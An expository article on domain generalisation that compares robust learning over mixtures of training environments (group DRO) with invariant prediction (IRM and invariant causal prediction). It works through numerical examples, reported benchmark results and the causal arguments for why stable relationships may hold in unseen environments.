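# Robust learning over mixtures of training environments versus invariant prediction in unseen environments

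## What are training environments, and what counts as interpolating or extrapolating?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several known sources so that it also works on data from a new one. The sources may be hospitals, countries, cameras or years. Two strategies use the divisions between these sources. Robust learning trains the model to do as well as possible on the worst-case mixture of the known sources. Invariant prediction looks for a relationship between inputs and target that is the same in every known source, in the hope that it also holds in new ones. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) described robust learning as interpolation and invariant prediction as extrapolation.

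Arjovsky and colleagues open with a thought experiment about telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cow pictures show grass in the first and 90% in the second. If the pictures are pooled, a learner can find only that cows go with grass. If they are kept separate, it can also find that the link between cows and grass varies by country while the shape of a cow does not. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely shuffle their data before training, which discards this information. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain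 similar mixes of writers.

### Environments, risk and the goal

Each country in the example is an *environment*, meaning a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution $P_e$ of the inputs X (here the pixels) and the target Y (here the word "cow" or "camel"). *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) also gives the examples of data from ten countries and economic data split into consecutive blocks of time. In both, the environments that matter include many unobserved ones, namely all the other countries and future economic conditions.

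The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

The loss ℓ scores a single prediction, such as 1 for the wrong animal and 0 for the right one, or the squared error when Y is a number. *Pooled training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores the environment labels and minimises the average loss over all training examples, so environments with more examples have more weight in that average.

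To say what success in a new environment means, one fixes a set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ of possible environments, larger than the training set, and scores a predictor by the worst of them:

$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R_e(f)$$

(OOD stands for "out of distribution".) Robust learning and invariant prediction both aim at a low value of this quantity, though only one has "robust" in its name. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, distinguishes robustness as a goal from robust optimisation as a method, since a low worst case over the training environments does not generally carry over to the larger set.

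Scoring by the maximum is not an obvious choice. Arjovsky considers averaging over environments instead, weighted by a prior probability for each, but doubts that anyone could usually write down such a prior or compute with it. He also concedes that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum, so that it fails to separate two predictors that differ only on the easy environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, accept the worst case for safety-critical uses but object that it is often needlessly conservative, because nobody expects an adversary to pick the next test environment.

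### Mixtures and the convex hull

Suppose that someone assembles a new collection by drawing each picture from the first country with probability 0.7 and from the second with probability 0.3. If cows make up the same share of the pictures in both countries, then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83% of the cows in the new collection stand on grass. Such a collection is a *mixture*. In general a mixture has the distribution

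$$P_\lambda = \sum_e \lambda_e P_e, \qquad \lambda_e \ge 0, \quad \sum_e \lambda_e = 1,$$

and the set of all mixtures is the *convex hull* of the training environments. No choice of weights takes the share of cows on grass below 80% or above 90%. A country where 10% of the cows stand on grass is therefore outside the hull, and a long way outside. To reach 10% by the same arithmetic one needs a weight of 8 on the first country and −7 on the second (8 × 80 − 7 × 90 = 10), and nobody can draw minus seven parts of a dataset.

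But a country with a share between 80% and 90% is not necessarily inside the hull. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) defines the hull as a set of joint distributions of inputs and labels, and the share of cows on grass is only one property of such a distribution. A third country might have 85% of its cows on grass and still fall outside because its photographers work at dusk, or because its camels graze on grass too.

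*Interpolation* here means that the test distribution lies inside the hull of the training environments, and *extrapolation* means that it lies outside. Rosenfeld and colleagues, who use this mixture definition, warn that the terms have no single agreed meaning, and two other usages cause confusion.

Extrapolation can refer to individual examples or to distributions. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that in high-dimensional data, a new example tends to fall outside the convex hull of the training examples even when the distribution has not changed. A model that classifies a new photograph from the first country can therefore be extrapolating in pixel space without extrapolating across distributions.

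In the other sense, "between the training environments" means at an intermediate value of some parameter of the process that generates the data, such as the brightness of the light or the amount of noise. This differs from a mixture, so a guarantee over mixtures does not by itself cover intermediate parameter values. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians with mean zero and variances 10 and 20 has variance 15, but it is not the Gaussian with variance 15. The mixture has heavier tails, and its average fourth power is 750 rather than 675. Any other weights give a different variance, so the intermediate Gaussian is not in the hull. The difference is easier to picture when the means differ. Mixing two Gaussians of variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, gives two humps and hardly any data near 0, where the intermediate Gaussian has its peak.

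### Interventions and spurious features

Mixing only reweights data that already exist. To describe environments outside the hull one needs some account of how the data arise, and work on invariant prediction usually borrows it from causal modelling. A *structural equation* gives the rule by which one variable takes its value from other variables and noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use three of them as their main example:

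- X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

One can read these equations as lines of code that run in order, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the first two. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y, and both help to predict Y. An *intervention* changes the equation for one variable and leaves the others unchanged. For example, it may set X₂ to zero, or to a million, regardless of Y. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new environment.

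Papers differ on which interventions belong in $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that creates no causal loop, preserves the expected value of Y given its direct causes, and keeps the variance of the noise in Y within a finite range. Bühlmann's condition is stricter about the noise because it requires the whole equation for Y, including the distribution of its noise term, to stay fixed while the distribution of X may change.

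A *spurious feature* is one whose relationship with Y changes from one environment to another. X₂ is spurious because an intervention can completely cut its link to Y, and the grass is spurious too. The training data may barely show this change. Suppose half the pictures in every country show cows, and 20% of the camels in every country stand on grass. A grassy picture then shows a cow with probability 80% in the first training country and 82% in the second. In the new country, where only 10% of the cows stand on grass, the probability is 33%, so a grassy picture is more likely to show a camel.

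### Two kinds of change

A *covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of X that leaves the conditional distribution of Y given X unchanged. Krueger and colleagues call a change in that conditional distribution *concept shift*. The two can occur together, and how a shift is classified depends on what X includes. The cow example involves concept shift if X is only the background, but it is a covariate shift if X is the whole picture, because the animal's shape identifies it as a cow even on a beach.

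This makes the best-known illustration of the problem slightly odd, as Arjovsky acknowledges. With unlimited and sufficiently varied data from a single country, pooled training would prefer the shape to the grass, because only the shape predicts the label perfectly. The failure comes from limited data, and especially from networks with more parameters than training examples.

Arjovsky and colleagues also built an example in which more data does not solve the problem. In Colored MNIST, the digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but they flip a random quarter of the labels, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The distribution of Y given X therefore changes between environments even when X is the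 entire image. When shape and colour point to different labels, the shape is right 43% of the time in the first training environment and 25% in the second, so colour is the better predictor on the training data. In the test environment, the shape is right in 96% of such cases.

The direction of causation affects which kind of change to expect. Krueger and colleagues note that when Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms, it is often more sensible to hold the distribution of X given Y fixed and let the frequency of each label vary. How the data are reweighted also matters. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, prove that reweighting a dataset by a function of X alone never changes the distribution of Y given X. Reweighting whole environments can change it. For example, blending the two coloured training environments replaces the 43% and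 25% above with a value in between.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No method can do well in every conceivable environment. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this by considering a region of inputs that occurs at test time but never in training. Two possible worlds can have opposite labels in that region and identical labels everywhere else. Both worlds produce the same training data, so any learner returns the same predictor in both. With only two possible labels, the predictor is right about each input in the region in exactly one of the worlds, so in at least one world it is wrong on at least half the region. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for learners that must recover a rule exactly. However small the class of candidate rules and however large the training set, some division of the inputs into domains makes generalisation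 fail for some target rule.

If labels can change arbitrarily, no predictor is guaranteed to work, even on familiar inputs. For example, every predictor that works in the first two countries will mislabel cows in an environment where everyone calls them "camels".

Choosing a method therefore means assuming which shifts will occur. Yang and colleagues describe the main options. The first is to guard against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Distance measures the size of a shift but not how it arises, so a set large enough to include the shifts that matter may also include many that the data-generating process could never produce, while a smaller set may miss the ones that matter. The second is to guard against recombinations of known groups, and the third is to use a causal model to specify which structural equations may change. *In Search of Lost Domain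 Generalization* (2020) makes the same point about algorithms that get no test data: they must assume some statistical regularity that training and test environments share, and they differ in which one they assume. Arjovsky requires that real problems approximately satisfy any such assumption and that approximate satisfaction be enough for an algorithm to benefit. These requirements conflict because stronger assumptions help more but hold less often.

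### The original contrast

Robust learning, usually in the form of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the largest risk among the training environments and relies on new environments being mixtures of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, seeks a representation of the inputs for which one predictor is optimal in every training environment. It assumes that what stays constant across those environments will also stay constant under other interventions. Arjovsky and colleagues write that robust learning generalises across interpolations of the training environments, while learning invariances with IRM makes extrapolation possible. At that point in the paper, they support this with the three-equation example, in which σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. They write that robust learning yields predictors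 that work well between those two values, while IRM yields predictors that work well for all values of σ².

The environment with σ² = 15 gives every linear predictor the same risk as an equal mixture of the two training environments, even though it is an intermediate setting of σ² rather than a mixture. This is because the risk of a linear predictor under squared error depends only on the variances and covariances of the three variables, which all change linearly with σ². The equality may not hold for nonlinear predictors or other losses.

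There are also intermediate options. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Wit, 2026) starts from two training environments and defines a series of increasingly large classes of test distributions, with protection against each. Interpreting the resulting predictor as causal requires further invariance assumptions, but stable prediction does not require a causal interpretation. IRM's "all σ" assumes that the rule linking X₁ to Y never changes. An intervention that made Y fall when X₁ rises would create an environment outside the hull, where the invariant predictor would get the sign wrong.

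## What does training for the worst mixture of environments guarantee?

Inside the convex hull, robust learning's guarantee doesn't require a causal model. It holds for any predictor and any loss because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

### The worst mixture is a single environment

The risk of a fixed predictor f on a mixture is the average of its risks in the training environments, weighted by the mixture weights λ_e, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

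$$R_\lambda(f) = \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) \;\le\; \max_e R_e(f)$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of the pictures from one country and 30% of those from another. Its error rate on a 70:30 mixture is 16%, and this rises linearly to a maximum of 30% as more weight moves to the second country. The worst mixture is a corner of the hull, which is a single training environment, so minimising the largest risk across the training environments also minimises the largest risk across every mixture of them.

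Protection against every mixture is a weak guarantee because it holds automatically. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that an adversary who can choose any mixture of the training environments can do no more harm than one who must choose a single environment. The same is true for pooled training, whose predictor never does worse on a mixture than in its own worst environment. Robust learning only reduces the loss in the worst environment, which is the upper limit on the loss for any mixture.

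Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove the same result for *regret*, the amount by which a predictor's risk in an environment exceeds the lowest risk the model class can reach there. Regret is convex in the weights, so its maximum over the hull is also at a corner. It is not linear in the weights because the best predictor changes with the mixture.

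If the distribution of X is the same in every environment, the guarantee also covers some environments that aren't mixtures of the training environments. For example, if Y is X plus noise in one training environment and 3X plus noise in another, an environment where Y is 2X plus noise lies between them but isn't a mixture of them. Freni and colleagues show that the largest training regret still bounds the regret there. The same bound for squared error can fail unless the noise variance is constant, because a noisier environment raises every predictor's error.

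### From the worst case to a weighted average

Arjovsky and colleagues subtract a constant r_e, the *baseline* of the environment, from each risk and write the robust objective as

$$R^{rob}(f) = \max_e \,[R_e(f) - r_e].$$

This maximum has kinks where one environment takes over from another as the worst, so one cannot simply set its derivative to zero. The usual way round this is to add a number M that acts as a ceiling, and to push the ceiling down:

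$$\min_{f,\,M} \; M \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_e(f) - r_e \le M \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

Each constraint gets a multiplier λ_e ≥ 0, which gives the Lagrangian

$$L(f, M, \lambda) = M + \sum_e \lambda_e\,[R_e(f) - r_e - M].$$

At a solution (f\*, M\*) the derivatives of L with respect to M and to the parameters of f are both zero:

$$1 - \sum_e \lambda_e = 0, \qquad \sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R_e(f^*) = 0$$

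The multipliers sum to one by the first equation, so they are mixture weights. The second equation makes f\* a stationary point of the risk on that mixture, so no small change of the parameters improves it to first order. λ_e is zero for every environment strictly below the ceiling, so only the worst environments have any weight. This is Proposition 2 of Arjovsky and colleagues, who assume differentiable risks and a technical condition on the constraints. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) proves it for any local minimum, assuming only differentiability, and extends it to infinite families of distributions.

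The two lines above make a small example. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise variance be 1 in the first environment (Y = X + noise) and 3 in the second (Y = 3X + noise). The predictor bX then has the risks

$$R_1(b) = (b-1)^2 + 1, \qquad R_2(b) = (b-3)^2 + 3.$$

With both baselines at zero, the robust solution is b = 2.5. Both risks equal 3.25 there, and moving b in either direction raises one of them. Their slopes are 3 and −1, which cancel when weighted by 1/4 and 3/4. Ordinary training on a dataset with three examples from the second environment for every one from the first would therefore also give b = 2.5.

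Arjovsky and colleagues regard this equivalence as a defect. If robust learning always ends at a stationary point of some mixture's risk, it can find only solutions that training on a suitably weighted dataset could also find. In their three-equation example, a large coefficient on the spurious X₂ lowers the risk on every mixture of the two training environments.

### What convexity adds

The risks in the small example are bowl-shaped, or convex, in b, so a stationary point is the global minimum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The robust solution is optimal for some mixture in the hull if the loss is convex in the parameters and the sets of parameters and distributions are convex and compact.

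That mixture is the *least favourable* one. If a share p of the data comes from the second environment, the lowest risk that any b can reach is 1 + 6p − 4p². This peaks at p = 3/4, where it equals 3.25, the same as the robust ceiling. So on the hardest mixture, the robust learner does as well as a learner who knew the mixture in advance.

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the stationary point may be useless for describing what weighted training would find. Słowik and Bottou sketch a case with two mirror-image S-shaped costs, which are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w) if we leave out a small quadratic term. The larger of the two is smallest at w = 0, where both are 0.76. But w = 0 is a local *maximum* of their average, which falls to 0.48 at w = 1, where one cost is 0.96 and the other 0. Minimising the average would therefore lead away from the robust solution. Sagawa and colleagues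 construct a similar case with two data points, in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Słowik and Bottou note that the usual algorithms for robust learning also miss such a solution, because they too work by reweighting. They suspect that large networks rarely have this problem, since the loss surface along their training paths is nearly flat in most directions. They see no substantial practical difference between running an efficient robust algorithm and training on a well-chosen mixture.

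They also prove a converse. Any local minimum of a mixture's risk is a local minimum of the robust objective if each baseline r_e equals the risk of that solution in environment e. With those baselines, every term of the maximum is zero at the solution, so improving the objective would require lowering every risk, which would also lower the mixture's risk. Pooled training is therefore a form of robust learning in which choosing the mixture's weights amounts to choosing the baselines.

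### Baselines and maximin effects

The baselines drop out of the derivatives, but they determine which environment counts as the worst. Three choices of baseline are common, and each gives a different slope in the small example. The last column shows the effect of raising the noise variance in the second environment from 3 to 10.

| Baseline r_e | Quantity compared across environments | Slope b, noise variance 3 | Slope b, noise variance 10 |
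|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Risk | 2.5 | 3 |
| Variance of Y | Explained variance (with its sign reversed) | 1 | 1 |
| Best achievable risk | Regret | 2 | 2 |

With a baseline of zero, the noisiest environment can determine the solution. At a noise variance of 10, the second environment is the worst for any predictor near the solution, so the learner fits it alone and ignores the first. Słowik and Bottou give the example of pictures from a bad camera, where the learner gives up a lot of performance on the other pictures for small gains on the bad ones, until it does about as badly on all of them. This levelling can also be desirable. In their illustration with a linear classifier, pooled training correctly classifies 97% of a majority and 58% of a minority, while robust learning correctly classifies 83% and 82%.

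Słowik and Bottou recommend using the best achievable risk in each environment as the baseline, estimated by training a separate model for each one. If one of these models performs unacceptably, they advise against robust learning, because no shared model can do better in that environment. The remedy is then better data or a better model for that environment.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, prefer the variance of Y. They object to regret because a single unusual environment can move the solution a long way. If a third environment with slope 9 joins the example, the regret solution moves from 2 to 5, the midpoint of the extremes, while the explained-variance solution stays at 1. They call the explained-variance solution the *maximin effects* because it maximises the smallest explained variance.

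For linear regression, when X has the same distribution in every environment, they prove that the maximin effects are the point closest to the origin in the convex hull of the environments' regression coefficient vectors, with distance measured through the covariance of X. In the example, the hull is the interval from 1 to 3, so the solution is 1. If the hull contains the origin, the solution is zero, because no predictor beats a constant prediction in every environment. Adding environments either leaves the solution unchanged or moves it closer to zero.

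One of their examples has two independent inputs. The first input's coefficient is always 1, while the second's varies uniformly between −4 and 6. Pooled regression gives both inputs a coefficient of 1, the average, so its predictions correlate negatively with Y whenever the second coefficient is below −1. The maximin effects are 1 and 0. Robust learning with this baseline therefore drops an input whose effect changes sign, even though its objective doesn't require invariance. It would keep an input whose effect varied between 2 and 6, and give it a coefficient of 2.

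When X has the same distribution in every environment, one can compute the solution by fitting each environment separately and averaging the fits with suitable weights, a method that Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) call *Magging*. Freni and colleagues prove that such an average is in general not optimal when the distribution of X differs between environments.

### The group DRO algorithm

For neural networks the standard method is the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, who call the environments groups. It keeps one weight per group, starting from equal weights, and repeats these steps:

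1. Draw a group at random and an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the group's weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight, which gives them more influence on the network's next updates. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and losses of 1.2 and 0.2, and each round updates both weights with η = 0.1. After one round the weights are about 0.52 and 0.48. After ten rounds at the same losses they would be 0.73 and 0.27. In practice, the gradient steps also reduce the larger loss, so the weights change more slowly as the losses get closer.

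Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version, which put all the weight on the group with the highest current average loss, was unstable. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between the worst-case loss of their solution, averaged over T steps, and the best possible worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Their method adds less than 5% to the computing time.

### Why large networks gained little at first

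Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets, with one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" tend to appear in contradictions. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

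| Training regime | Dataset | Pooled, training data | Group DRO, training data | Pooled, test data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ₂ penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ₂ penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
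| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods fit almost every training example. A network with nearly zero loss on every example has nearly zero loss in every group, so it minimises the average and the maximum at once, and no trade-off between them remains. The failure on the worst group appears only on new data. In Sagawa and colleagues' figures, group DRO gives no improvement on CelebA, almost none on MultiNLI and a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds, although they summarise the results as no improvement.

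A strong ℓ₂ penalty, which discourages large parameters, prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, as does stopping early. The network must then make some training errors, and pooled training allows more of them in the small group, whereas group DRO keeps that group's error down.

The 79-point gap on Waterbirds with early stopping overstates the advantage of group DRO, because early stopping made pooled training far worse on the small group. The same paper includes a fairer comparison, in which each method uses its own best settings. Worst-group accuracy is then 63.7% for pooled training and 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO lowers average accuracy by one to four points. Sampling every group equally often gives a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, so most of the gain on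 images comes from balancing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reaches only 64.8%, below pooled training, so the adaptive weights matter there.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the failure under standard training mathematically. They consider every method that trains on a weighted sum of the example losses, including methods that change the weights during training, such as group DRO. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained with squared loss on linearly independent inputs, each gradient step adds a combination of the input vectors to the parameters. The weights change the proportions of that combination, but from a given starting point only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at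 the same model as pooled training.

In an experiment with a linear model on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, pooled training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. A mild ℓ₂ penalty made no difference. A penalty 100 times as large separated the three models, but it also kept the training loss above zero. For very wide networks under squared loss, it can be proved that if the regularised training error falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised pooled training by at most the order of √ε. The weights can therefore matter only if regularisation worsens the fit to the training data.

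These proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks after very long training, and they assume that each example's weight settles at a value above zero. The 17 points on Waterbirds suggest that real networks do not behave exactly as the proofs predict. The proofs also do not cover the effect of weights early in training. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again finds a strong early effect that fades with further training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models that early phase mathematically.

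Freni and colleagues replace the neural network with a random forest. They grow the trees as usual and then recompute the values in the leaves to minimise the largest risk across environments, which is a convex problem. In a simulation with three environments, the mean squared distance from the ideal robust function was 2.25 for their forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with group DRO. The network did worse than the ordinary forest even though it was trained to minimise the largest risk and the ordinary forest ignored the environments. Guarantees for neural networks without convexity remain narrow. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) provides one for a single neuron.

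Group DRO, the standard algorithm, can make language models less accurate. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians, treating the nine main types of communication as groups. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, group DRO lowered the three smaller models' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) on these types by an average of 1.9 points. They attribute this to noisy weights, since a small batch may contain few or no examples of a group, and to the algorithm's emphasis on groups that are not really hard. Their version smooths each group's loss over time, raises the weight only of groups that stay difficult, and never lowers the weight of the others. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning at all four sizes, but by only about one point on average.

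### When the guarantee holds on new data

The vertex argument covers new proportions of the old environments, but it fails if an environment itself changes. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this by removing every blond man with glasses from the CelebA training set, so that no mixture of the training groups contained such a picture, and then testing the blond men group only on men with glasses. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO was 59.8%, against 89.3% on the original data. In a milder change, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. This lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by only about two points once Jo and colleagues had corrected some wrong labels in the original data.

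Their own method also trains against the worst small shift in each group's distribution within the network's internal representation, allowing larger shifts for smaller groups. It reached 72.1% on the men with glasses. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, pursue a similar aim with generative models, which can produce examples that no reweighting of the training set contains. Both approaches protect against a larger set of distributions, but their designers have to guess which distributions to add.

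Each environment also needs enough data, because the guarantee concerns true risks while the algorithm uses only sample averages. With 56 independent examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of four percentage points. Overfitting adds to this error. In the Waterbirds network with a strong ℓ₂ penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where C is a constant to tune. In the terms used above, this is a negative baseline, and it increases the loss most for the smallest groups. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

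Training also requires choosing the penalty strength, the value of C and when to stop. Average accuracy is a poor guide to these choices, since it was above 94% for the CelebA network that failed on most blond men. Sagawa and colleagues use worst-group accuracy on held-out data instead. This requires group labels for the held-out data as well as the training set, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such labels are often unavailable in practice.

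## Why might a relationship that is stable across training environments hold in new ones?

When a new environment is not a mixture of the training environments, researchers usually assume that the process that produces Y from its causes works the same way in every environment, so a predictor that copies this process should also work in the new one.

### The causal argument

In the three-equation example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the equation Y ← X₁ + noise determines Y. An intervention may make X₁ a hundred times as large, or replace the equation for X₂ with one that does not depend on Y. Neither intervention changes the equation for Y, so the average of Y among cases with X₁ = 3 stays at 3. Among cases with X₂ = 3, the average of Y is 2.86 when σ² is 10, but it drops to 0 once X₂ no longer depends on Y.

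The same reasoning applies to any equation that produces Y from its direct causes and an independent noise term. If an intervention leaves that equation and its noise unchanged, the distribution of Y given its causes also stays the same. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The result holds for interventions of any size, so the new environment may be arbitrarily far from the training data.

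If the distribution of Y given some set of features is the same in every environment, including the test environment, a stable predictor can use those features alone to predict the average of Y. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that this predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error over all test distributions with this property, though that error could still be large. For any such distribution, an adversary could alter the remaining features until they carry no further information about Y. The stable predictor ignores those features, so its error would stay the same, and no other predictor could then do better.

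The argument assumes that the noise in Y is independent of the causes, which fails when a hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Suppose sicker patients receive higher doses of a drug and die more often, but the data do not record how sick they are. A new rule for setting doses leaves the drug's effect on each patient unchanged but changes the death rate among patients on a given dose. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow for such hidden causes. They call the part of the equation for Y that depends on X the *causal function*. They prove that this function has the lowest worst-case squared error if the possible interventions include one that makes X independent of the hidden causes, such as assigning doses at random.

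These are worst-case results, and a stable predictor can be more conservative than necessary. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), Gu, Fang and colleagues give a version of the cow example in which the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in the other. A stable predictor ignores the background because its reliability varies. This is the right choice if the match rate falls to 0% in a new environment, but the background would still help if the rate stayed above 50%.

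Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average performance over new environments. They let X₂ equal γY plus noise, with a new random γ in each environment. If γ averages zero, the stable predictor does better on average than one trained on pooled data. Otherwise, it does better only if γ varies enough. A predictor tuned to a limited set of interventions can also do better than the causal function within that set, but Christiansen and colleagues prove that it may do worse than the causal function if the actual interventions go beyond the set.

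### Invariant causal prediction

Haavelmo's observation leads from causes to stability. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed it by searching for sets of variables that predict Y in the same way in every environment and treating that stability as evidence of causation. In its linear form, their method assumes that

$$Y = \mu + \sum_{j \in S^*} \gamma_j X_j + \varepsilon.$$

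Here S\* is an unknown set of variables, and the noise ε is independent of the variables in it. The intercept μ, the coefficients γ_j and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment, while the distribution of X may change freely. The direct causes of Y form such a set if no intervention acts on Y itself, and nobody needs to know which variables the interventions changed.

The faster of their two procedures works as follows:

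1. Choose a subset of the variables and fit one linear regression of Y on it, using the data from all environments.
2. For each environment, test whether the residuals (the differences between Y and its prediction) have the same mean and variance there as in the other environments. Reject the subset if they differ significantly.
3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one, and keep only the variables that appear in all the subsets that passed.

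A variant of the three-equation example shows what the last step does. Let X₁, the noise in Y and the noise in X₂ all have variance 1 in the first environment. The table gives the best coefficients for each subset in this environment and in two possible second environments, with the residual variance in brackets.

| Variables used | First environment | Second environment: variance of X₁ is 4 | Second environment: noise variance of X₂ is 4 |
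|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (2) | – (5), rejected | – (2), passes |
| X₁ | 1 (1) | 1 (1), passes | 1 (1), passes |
| X₂ | 0.67 (0.67) | 0.83 (0.83), rejected | 0.33 (1.33), rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 (0.5), passes | 0.8 and 0.2 (0.8), rejected |

If the variance of X₁ changes, two subsets pass, and X₁ is the only variable they share, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. If the noise in X₂ changes instead, the empty set also passes, so the method identifies no cause.

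Because of this caution, the method names a variable outside S\* at most 5% of the time, provided each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time. It can make that mistake only when it rejects S\*, because otherwise every variable it keeps belongs to S\*. With a single environment, it always accepts the empty set, so it names no variables. With unlimited data, adding environments can expand the set of causes it identifies but never shrink it. Bühlmann notes that if the environments affect Y directly, the tests will typically reject every subset once there are enough data, so the method again names nothing.

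Bühlmann also reports a test on yeast that measured the activity of 6,170 genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast and the other of 1,479 samples, each from a strain with one gene deleted. The task was to predict which other genes would be strongly affected by deletions held out of the training data. At the strictest setting, the method found only eight effects, six of which were real. When its predictions were ranked by confidence, the first five were all correct, while most competing methods did no better than random guessing.

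Searching over subsets takes a lot of computation, since 30 variables have about a billion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty subset gives the same non-zero regression in two environments, even for linear models with exactly known covariances. No algorithm can therefore be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the method also fails on the original three-equation example. The noise in Y is larger in one environment than in the other, so the residuals from the correct regression on X₁ differ between environments and the test rejects that regression.

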